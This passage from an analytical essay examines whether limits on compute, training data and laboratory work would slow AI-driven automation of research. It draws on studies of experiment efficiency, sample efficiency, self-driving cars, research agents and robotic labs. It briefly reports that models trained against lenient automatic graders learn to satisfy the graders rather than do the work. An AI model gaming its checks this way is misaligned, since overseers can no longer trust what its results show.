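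The estimates also leave out experiments. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but more thinking still helps less when experiments don't increase. Under Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth, the returns are then multiplied by the weight of thinking in research. With a weight of 0.5, Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.6 to 0.95, and progress fades. With a weight of 0.7, it becomes 0.84 to 1.33, and progress could either fade or accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share is the right weight, even the highest of the three central estimates falls to about 0.63.

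Cunningham and colleagues address the same question using recent models, whose ability they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. The index rose by about 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Staff at Anthropic said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. That would be a gain of only about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high.

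By this rough measure, AI did not contribute enough to sustain an acceleration with a fixed supply of chips. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, so the figure is weak evidence about the newest models.

### Getting more from each experiment

An AI that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding, using eight open-ended AI research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested described an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every trial, ran it on a single H100. The AI then read the results and designed the next experiment, and could use up to 40 hours of chip time. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked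 with the same coding agent and limits, and took the best human attempt on each task.

Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

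In the constant-elasticity formula, this skill has the same effect as a larger supply of experiments, so it raises the ceiling. If an AI with a 2.3-fold advantage replaced researchers as good as these experts, a ceiling of 5 would become 11.5. A forecast that treats the number of chips as a fixed limit on experiments would leave out this effect.

The tasks were easier to learn from than much of the research at a leading AI company. Each ran on one chip, and scoring an attempt typically took less than ten minutes. None required the AI to judge whether a result from a small model would hold in a large one, which Gundlach and colleagues expect to be the main difficulty. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method, because researchers often have to devise their own measure of success. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could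 be due to chance.

The AI's ideas were also conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the solutions that AI models submitted and found none with a major component new to the literature. The human experts didn't produce one either. So the results are good evidence that AI can search known methods with less computing, but they don't show whether it can find an advance as important as the transformer that way.

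A smaller trial in the same study comes closest to testing whether thinking can replace computing. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) or the experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment early. It used computing 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost was 53% higher. The 95% interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain, but efficiency also rose with more thinking at the lower levels they tried.

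An AI that could reliably predict an experiment's result would not have to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main trials. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. On the present trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. The experiments were small, and each model could see earlier results from the same attempt, so the test is weaker evidence about methods that nobody has tried.

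### What researchers see as the limits

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Computing came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Some of those who mentioned computing saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more. Others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

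Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A company that can't do this by thinking has to use compute on experiments to find out.

The interviews show that concern about computing is common among people who do this work, but not how much limited computing would slow them down. Only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited took part, and those who mentioned computing may have thought it a minor limit or a serious one. The interviews also took place before the rapid improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn measured.

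### Experiments that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies test how well labour can substitute for compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. If teams with many researchers and few chips kept up with the others, labour could replace compute fairly easily. To find out whether experiments must get larger as the largest models do, the company would also have to try the teams' discoveries at full scale, which would make the test even more expensive.

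The cheapest alternative Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. But doubling the amount of thinking gives nearly the same gain whether the ceiling is low or there is none, and managers could not guess precisely enough to tell the two apart. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, mainly because it costs less. Another advantage is that a company could increase AI labour a hundredfold. The formula would then give a twofold gain if σ is 0.5 and a tenfold gain if σ is 1, a difference large enough to show up even in a rough measure of progress.

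## Real-world data for training AI to do research

An AI has to learn how to choose experiments and interpret their results before it can do research, so a shortage of training data can delay the AI itself. Scarce chips and slow trials, by contrast, delay the projects it works on.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. Suppose a company wants to train an AI to plan chemistry experiments and already has a million published papers. Another million similar papers would increase the quantity of its data. The company could raise the quality by removing papers with careless methods, or by paying leading chemists to write step-by-step solutions to hard problems.

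Coverage means whether the training data show a skill at all. Published papers mostly describe experiments that worked and omit the failures, so they may show little of how a chemist decides that an approach has failed. If so, more papers won't help much, and a company training AI to do chemistry research would need other records, such as laboratory notebooks or recordings of chemists at work.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and cites guesses that they use around 20% of their computing power to generate more. But spending more doesn't immediately increase the number of experts who can build training tasks. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds these tasks for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that some require people who are very good at attacking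 AI systems with hidden instructions, and that a limited number of them are available to hire. He expects that building such tasks too quickly would produce bad ones.

### Reed's argument that the data do not exist

Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI company could completely automate AI research and still not have an AI that is good at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reed expects that an AI improving itself in isolation would get better at tests but not much better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

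Reed's first premise is that skill needs practice. Models that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam could still lose at tic-tac-toe, whereas their abilities should be fairly even if AI had a single general intelligence that grew with each model. Reed also points to companies' heavy reliance on reinforcement learning to improve their models. In this method, a model attempts a task many times and a scoring program rewards the successful attempts. Mechanize, a start-up that builds such tasks, describes one engineer spending a week on each to correct a single failure observed in a leading model.

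The second premise is that AI companies lack the data to train AI on most tasks. People have written a great deal about negotiating, running companies and designing weapons, but they have left few step-by-step records of how they did these things. Reed compares training on such writing to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Software is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed guesses that if the Internet had never existed, companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing data on coding, and he thinks they are in that position for most other tasks.

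He concludes from this that better sample efficiency won't solve the problem. An AI that learns a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing if it has no examples. That is true, but few research skills are completely undocumented. A model can read textbooks, peer reviews, published laboratory protocols and scientists' memoirs, and human students also learn from descriptions before they practise. Reed's argument is better read as a claim that descriptions cannot replace practice, however well an AI learns from them.

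Reed's last premise is that AI companies cannot simulate the missing practice. One difficulty is checking whether the AI has succeeded. Reed says that on a well-known coding test, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. An AI trained against those graders would learn to satisfy them. The other difficulty is that some information doesn't exist until someone acts. Customers reveal what they will pay for by buying it, so no simulator can contain their choices beforehand. Facts about the physical world can also stay unknown until someone tests them. Reed doubts that a future model could design a better military drone without feedback from soldiers at the front or from the crashes of its first prototypes.

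If this is right, AI will acquire most abilities only as companies put it to work and collect data on how it performs. Reed makes an exception for coding and for some legal, marketing and communications work, where an AI company can be its own customer. This exception partly covers AI research, so his essay challenges forecasts of AI in biology or engineering more than forecasts of AI that can write AI software.

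### Learning from few examples

How much real-world data an AI needs depends on how efficiently it learns. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He puts the gap at close to a million-fold, though it would be 50,000-fold at ten trillion tokens, the low end of his range.

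Larger models learn more from each example, but Patel calculates from a standard scaling formula that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same performance. He also doesn't think an evolutionary head start explains why people need less data than models, since the human genome is about three gigabytes and a leading model takes up terabytes.

The sample efficiency of models and people is only roughly comparable. A reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* pointed out in a comment that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own attempts, while pretraining mostly feeds a model text that others wrote. Some of the gap in sample efficiency may therefore come from the kind of data a model receives rather than how well it learns.

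Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, accepts that inefficient training can still be worthwhile, because a company pays for it once and every copy of the model then has the skill. This works well for skills that many researchers share, such as writing code to analyse results, but badly for skills that only one laboratory needs. Patel describes a biologist who has to look at slides and decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. Patel answers that nobody would find it worth building a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, whereas a human assistant learns such tasks on the job.

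Slow feedback makes the problem worse. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel argues that reinforcement learning needs tasks that an AI can repeat thousands of times from the same starting point, and a way to check success. A thousand copies of a model can each try to add the same missing feature to identical copies of a program, but they can't each run the same company for five years. A clinical trial has the same drawback because it may take years, and researchers cannot rerun it with one decision changed to see whether that decision mattered.

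Patel expects companies to get around this by having AI learn from its work for customers. In one method, a copy of the model works with a user for a week, and the company then trains the original model to make the same predictions as the experienced copy. He imagines early versions of this by the end of 2027. But in December 2025, he thought AI might take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

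### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are an example of AI that had to learn in the real world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares them with AlphaZero, which learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. The cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, and data from those drives helped engineers improve the software again. But this took more than two decades because, for safety, each round could be only a little more ambitious than the last.

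By 2026 the slow method had produced a working service. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was offering driverless rides in 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone that month. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026).

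Waymo also trains and tests its software in simulation. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and billions of miles in simulation. The simulator that Waymo (2026) introduced in February can generate events that are almost impossible to record in large numbers, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

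Waymo still moves into new settings in stages. According to its *From the road* (2026), it opened its Dallas service to people on a waiting list in February and to everyone in August, but still had to do another round of driverless testing before it could carry passengers on the city's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company paused its driverless freeway rides across the country in November, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene. Billions of simulated miles had not made its cars reliable enough in construction zones, a fairly ordinary situation.

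A mistake in a laboratory usually wastes time and materials but doesn't kill anyone, so an AI could practise more freely there than on the road. But a scientist may wait months to find out whether an experiment worked, whereas a driver knows within seconds whether a manoeuvre did. The two decades are also mainly evidence about software that learns inefficiently. A teenager, as Patel notes, needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive.

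### Davidson's reply

Davidson accepts that today's AI would need an enormous amount of data to automate the whole economy, but he expects later, more sample-efficient AI to do it. In his account, AI first takes over AI research, and a software intelligence explosion follows inside a data centre. The resulting AI researchers then develop a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. They might do this by improving how models train, how models learn within a single session, or how models practise on data they generate, or by finding a wholly new approach. AI would take on most other jobs only after that, and would need no more examples than a human trainee.

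The need for real-world data depends on whether a learning algorithm developed on computer tasks would work elsewhere. Davidson argues that it would, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero's learning method works for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but later found that it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, the human brain evolved for life on the savannah but can also learn string theory.

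These examples aren't equally good evidence. Chess and Go both have exact rules and allow a program to play millions of games against itself, so AlphaZero shows only that an algorithm can work in two similar fields. The transformer has worked in fields that are less alike, but it didn't become sample-efficient by doing so. Patel says that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks. Davidson's argument requires an algorithm that learns from few examples in one field and still learns from few in another. Humans are the one clear case of such learning, which proves that it is possible but not that AI researchers would quickly find an algorithm for it.

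Reed is doubtful about this reply. He asks how AI researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Davidson answers that computer tasks already vary a great deal. A company could develop an algorithm on mathematics and coding, then see how quickly it learns an online role-playing game, specialised accounting software or a badly designed government IT system. It could also include a few real-world tasks. Success on all of these would be strong evidence that the algorithm could cope with a new job.

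Computer tasks usually give quick, repeatable feedback, which might spoil the test because an algorithm could do well on all of them and still learn little from a single slow trial. But companies could partly imitate slow research by allowing only one or two attempts at each task, delaying the results and adding noise to them. That makes Reed's objection about testing weaker than his point about missing information. Even an excellent learner has to wait for customers to choose or for an experiment to finish, and according to Transformer, both sides mostly agree that AI would still face such delays.

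### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Davidson also thinks people could collect the remaining real-world data quickly. He calculates that if 1,000 people in a given job recorded their screens and wore cameras on their heads, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience within four months.

Davidson's arithmetic is correct. A thousand people working for a third of a year do 333 years of work, or about 670,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. Whether this is enough depends on how much more experience an AI needs than a person. A scientist with ten years of training and practice has had about a thirtieth as much experience, so an AI could need 30 times as much as a person and still learn the job. If it needed 1,000 times as much, the recordings would supply only about 3% of that. Reed's guess about coding without the Internet, ten billion hours or more, is at least five million working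 years. That is about 15,000 times Davidson's figure, mainly because Reed has today's models in mind.

Recording more people does not make each recording cover a longer period. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule for rentosertib, so a four-month recording could not have covered all of that work. A thousand recordings would probably include teams at every stage, but an AI watching them wouldn't see how a choice made at the start of such a project turned out. Old notebooks and emails might fill some of the gaps. But for skills that research teams can judge only at the end of a long project, recording could easily have to last several years instead of four months.

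Employers would also have to agree. A drug company's records of failed compounds are valuable partly because its competitors don't have them. Davidson suggests that AI companies could pay more for such records than their owners could earn from them, or train a separate model that only the owner may use. He admits that firms might not trust the arrangement and that employees might resist training their replacements. Even so, he guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

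Reed told Transformer that he expects more friction. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained each step aloud, he suspects that AI developers would first need months of recordings, that their initial attempt to use them would fail, and that learning how to use this kind of data would take more time. He thinks many small delays like these could add several years.

### How far data would slow an intelligence explosion

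Davidson's essay also examines whether data could slow the explosion itself. He doesn't expect quantity to be a problem, because better software can reach the same ability with less data and computing, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. He expects more trouble from the data's quality and coverage.

Companies now improve data quality largely by copying what skilled people can do. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Improving data becomes harder once AI is better than the people it learns from, because it would then have to produce better examples than any that exist. It could perhaps do this by thinking about each example for a long time, but that uses scarce computing power. Davidson expects a one-time slowdown in progress when AI passes the human level. He adds that data in many areas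 are already close to that level, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

The coverage problem arises because AI would keep inventing techniques that no human has written about. Today's models understand the transformer well because they have read millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use it, not just the original paper. If AI invented something equally important, no such material would exist at first. AI might then fall behind human researchers on its own new techniques, even if it matched them on old ones. It could write the missing examples itself, but this would take a lot of computing power, and models often learn less from purely synthetic data than from a mixture that includes human work.

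Davidson thinks neither effect would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken twelve, six and three months. If data problems make each one take 50% longer, they take eighteen, nine and four and a half months, and each is still twice as fast as the one before. This holds only if the slowdown stays roughly constant. If the multiplier doubled with every advance, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, each advance would take eighteen months and progress would not accelerate. Davidson argues that the slowdown should stay about the same, since every new technique starts without a library, and that it will shrink once AI becomes sample-efficient.

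He would be surprised if these effects more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. He doesn't derive this figure from measurements, so it is best treated as an informed guess. It could also be too low. Davidson and Reed both consider it plausible that much of what researchers have measured as progress in algorithms came from better data. If so, some of the past progress that forecasters extrapolate depended on human experts, who would have less and less to teach AI.

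Davidson concedes more about the period before the explosion. He thinks data might significantly delay the automation of AI research itself, because companies have plenty of examples of code but far fewer of research taste. They may have to record their researchers at work or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. How long this takes depends mainly on how well the skills models learn by reinforcement learning carry over to tasks they have not practised.

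### How far trained skills carry over

AI companies are betting that the skills models learn in training carry over well to new kinds of work. A model that practises on millions of tasks of thousands of kinds might learn to plan, recover from mistakes and adapt to unfamiliar work. It would then need few examples of any particular research job. Patel calls whether this will happen an open empirical question, and the public evidence either way is mostly indirect.

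Slow progress in using ordinary computer programs counts against strong transfer. Success is easy to check, for example by seeing whether the AI ordered the right item, but Patel finds that models have improved much more slowly at this than at coding. He blames the difficulty of practising, because websites block thousands of automated attempts and developers have had to build copies of each site by hand. If practice in coding had given models a general skill at working with computers, the difficulty of practising on websites should have mattered less. But the slow progress may have other causes, including the small amount of good visual data in pretraining.

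Patel describes job advertisements for people who convert old documents into polished Word files, and says that teaching each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. This spending also suggests that companies don't expect their models to learn such skills unaided, since they would then have less reason to pay for it. But they might pay simply because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it for every customer.

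There are also signs of transfer. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) reports that when researchers trained the open model Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. The essay treats this as a lucky result that researchers couldn't produce at will, and calls using reinforcement learning on entirely unfamiliar problems a new area of research. Davidson is far more optimistic about what comes later, but also says that transfer from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited.

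### Agents on open-ended research problems

AI research should be the easiest kind of research for AI to learn. Its code is public, most of its experiments run on computers, and the companies that want to automate it employ many of its best researchers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he now believes AI will eventually do all AI research.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that no model could have seen the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and additional credit for experiments. The researchers who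 wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their first ideas also resembled those of the human authors, but the agents gave up these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent.

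This is what we would expect if the problem were gaps in the training data. A model can learn engineering from public code and what a plausible idea looks like from published papers, but neither contains much about how a researcher decides whether a failed test is a reason to drop an idea or to design a better test. Other explanations would also fit, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become stuck in their first conclusions.

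The trial was also small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and already had their own ways of answering the questions. But the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when it worked on one of the questions with different software. Companies have since released stronger models. In Jaffe and Sherburn's trials, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than experts did, but most of those experiments took minutes to score, so a model could learn from one before moving on to the next. They resemble the tasks models practise on much more than a question that takes human authors months to answer does.

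A forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher therefore has to allow time for AI to acquire this kind of judgement, even though the work involves almost no physical experiments. An AI company with 1,000 researchers could record 333 years of work in four months. But if a typical project lasts several months, each researcher would finish perhaps one in that time, so the company would have at most about a thousand finished projects, and fewer if people work in teams. That might be plenty for an AI that learned as well as a doctoral student, but nobody knows whether it would be enough for today's models.

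Companies would need fewer recordings if AI could judge research well enough to train other AI. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents submit drafts to AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The agents' reviewer also listed the most serious faults alongside many trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

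## Laboratory work and how far machines can do it

An AI that can plan physical experiments must still direct human technicians or control robots to carry them out. The pace of research will therefore depend partly on how many technicians or robots are available and how reliably they work.

### How much of research needs hands

In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett examined how much of a researcher's job is pure thinking. They took 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in O\*NET, a US survey of occupations, and judged whether each needs only abstract reasoning, meaning linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. They found six that do, including writing papers, applying for grants and advising doctors, but only one of these was among the five tasks rated most important. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether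 they need only abstract reasoning, complex computer skills or someone to be physically present. They concluded that much of research needs more than abstract reasoning, and that AI will therefore automate many other jobs before it fully automates research.

All these labels are guesses, and a task can fail the test without requiring physical work. The eight tasks that failed include planning studies and investigating the causes of disease, which a scientist can do largely from a desk. Only three plainly describe bench work: handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating equipment such as electron microscopes.

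A count of tasks also doesn't show how many hours each one takes. A scientist might spend two weeks a year on grant applications and half of every week at the bench, yet each counts as one task. Weighting the tasks by their importance scores hardly changes the result (abstract reasoning falls from 43% of the total to 40%), and those scores don't measure time either. A forecast needs the share of hours spent on each kind of task, because that share limits the speed-up under Amdahl's law.

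Even the share of hours would not give a firm upper limit, because an AI can direct human technicians. Suppose hands-on work takes 40% of the hours in a laboratory. If AI took over everything else, the same people could spend all their time at the bench and run 2.5 times as many experiments without robots. The laboratory could then hire more technicians, who need less training than scientists.

### People working on an AI's advice

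Scientists already carry out experiments that AI suggests. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a case in which researchers who engineer immune cells to fight cancer showed their data to GPT-5 Pro. The model proposed an explanation they had partly missed and a series of experiments to test it. The researchers still had to do the bench work, which they already knew how to do.

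*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether advice from AI could make up for a lack of training. The researchers mainly worried that AI might help novices make dangerous viruses. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone could use the rest of the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

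The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). AI users had a higher success rate at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

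Advice from mid-2025 models therefore didn't replace training, though it may have helped a little. The trial could easily have missed a larger effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The reasons for failure matter more for a forecast than the overall result. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to see whether the cells are healthy, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it hard without a teacher. Yet more than half of those without AI succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video shows movements that text can only describe. Assembling DNA went badly because the models often recommended the wrong sequences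 and reagents. These were mistakes in planning rather than in manual work, and better models could avoid them.

The trial did not test how novices would do with the models of late 2026, or with a system that watched through a camera and corrected mistakes as they happened. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI users never uploaded an image. The trial also did not include trained technicians, who can already pipette accurately and keep cells sterile. A company that needed people to do lab work for its AI would presumably hire technicians first, and they would need the AI mainly to decide what to do next.

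### How an automated laboratory works

Robots can replace some of these technicians. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that chooses, carries out and analyses physical experiments by itself within a defined domain. One of the best-known is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders, including materials for batteries.

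*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory where software proposes a recipe for a target material by searching published papers for similar materials. A second program suggests a temperature, and the laboratory's control system then turns the recipe into instructions for the robots.

The physical steps imitate what a chemist would do. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that weighs the powders into a vial with ethanol and ten small ceramic balls, then shakes the vial to make a slurry. The slurry dries in a crucible, which a robot arm moves to a furnace. Once the product has cooled, another arm shakes it loose, sieves it and presses it into a disc.

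The disc then goes into an X-ray diffractometer. The angles at which a powder scatters X-rays depend on how its atoms are arranged, so software can estimate which compounds are present by comparing the pattern with those of known or predicted structures. If the target makes up half of the product or less, the software picks different ingredients or another temperature, and the process repeats.

### What the A-Lab made

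The A-Lab's first major paper reported that the lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none were new. They thought two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. The predictions had given each element its own positions, which would have made the materials new. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did.

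Szymanski and colleagues write in their *Author Correction* that "new" meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and left four inconclusive, so the corrected paper reports 36 successes out of 57 targets. But that count includes partly disordered versions of targets, so it doesn't resolve the objection that the laboratory had discovered nothing.

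The dispute was about predicting materials and interpreting results. Leeman and colleagues called it impressive that robots could take over the labour-intensive steps. The robots tested 353 recipes in those 17 days, or about 21 a day, and 30% produced their targets.

The A-Lab could use only a narrow range of methods, however. It handles samples in open air, so Szymanski and colleagues chose only targets they expected to be stable in air. Eleven of the 17 clear failures involved slow reactions. A chemist would normally try regrinding the product or heating it for longer, but the A-Lab's software could not choose these steps. When the researchers reground failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets.

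In more recent work that suits the laboratory's strengths, Walters and colleagues heated every possible pair of 46 common ingredients, 1,035 pairs in all, to test Tammann's rule. Under this old rule of thumb, solids start to react at about two thirds of the melting temperature of whichever melts first. Only about a quarter of the pairs reacted at that temperature. They combined these results with published ones to build a model that predicts the temperature at which reactions start, with an average error of 88 °C, compared with 131 °C for the rule. The experiments also produced a public record of about 750 failures, which scientific papers usually leave out.

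People still did part of the work. They ground some ingredients by hand so that the dispenser could handle them, and the robots could not recover 26 of the samples as powder. Experts also checked the software's identification of the products, the step that had caused the dispute over the A-Lab paper three years earlier. Where they disagreed with its results, they redid the analysis themselves.

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. The A-Lab's 2023 rate of 21 recipes a day would be about 100 times that of a chemist who finished one every five days. The laboratory runs overnight, but the robots can't always recover when a rack jams or a sample spills. A graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed, using the laboratory's cameras.

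### GPT-5 and cell-free protein production

The A-Lab's software was built for one kind of chemistry, but OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a general-purpose model, GPT-5, to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. They used the system to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, cell extract and chemicals rather than in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find the mixture that produced a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram.

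GPT-5 designed each batch of mixtures, and a checking program rejected any that the robots couldn't make. Ginkgo's software turned the rest into robot commands. The robots dispensed the ingredients into plates with 384 small wells, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

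Very few of GPT-5's mistakes reached the robots. Smith and colleagues found serious flaws in only two of the 480 plates it designed in the main rounds. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose.

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, prepared the cell extract and the other ingredients, and loaded them into the machines. When repeated measurements of the same mixture varied too much, they reformulated several solutions and tested them by hand so that the robots could dispense them accurately. They also bought many of the extra ingredients GPT-5 suggested. The winning mixture set the record in tubes that people had filled. In the robots' 384-well plates, it made only about a tenth as much protein, probably because less oxygen reached it.

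It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the model first had access to the web and to the paper describing the previous record, but the staff had just improved the DNA and the cell extract.

The biology itself seems to have caused little of the delay. If all the plates in each round had run at once, six rounds of 20 hours would have taken five days, not six months. Most of the remaining time must have gone to waiting for machines, preparing materials and changing the process between rounds. More equipment and better organisation could shorten all of these.

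The result is also narrow. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that it covers one protein and one production system, and that the work still needed experienced operators. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six reached a level that a standard laboratory test could detect.

Google has since given AI agents closer control of a robot. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese news report from October, describes agents that design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot and use the results to plan the next round. Their software keeps a continually updated model of the bench, called a digital twin, which includes the robot arm's position, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before the robot moves, the software checks the plan for problems such as collisions and containers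 that don't match.

In one of Google's tests, the agents thought they had found a better molecule, but control experiments showed that it didn't recognise its target. The agents changed their design rules, and the next round went better. Researchers still reviewed the designs and protocols and supervised the robot. Google describes the system as a research prototype.

### Where the loop breaks

A robot's log records the commands its software sent, which may differ from what happened on the bench. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, therefore distinguish the commanded experiment from the realised one. If a pipette tip clogs, for example, a well may receive half the intended dose, but the instrument will still report a number for it.

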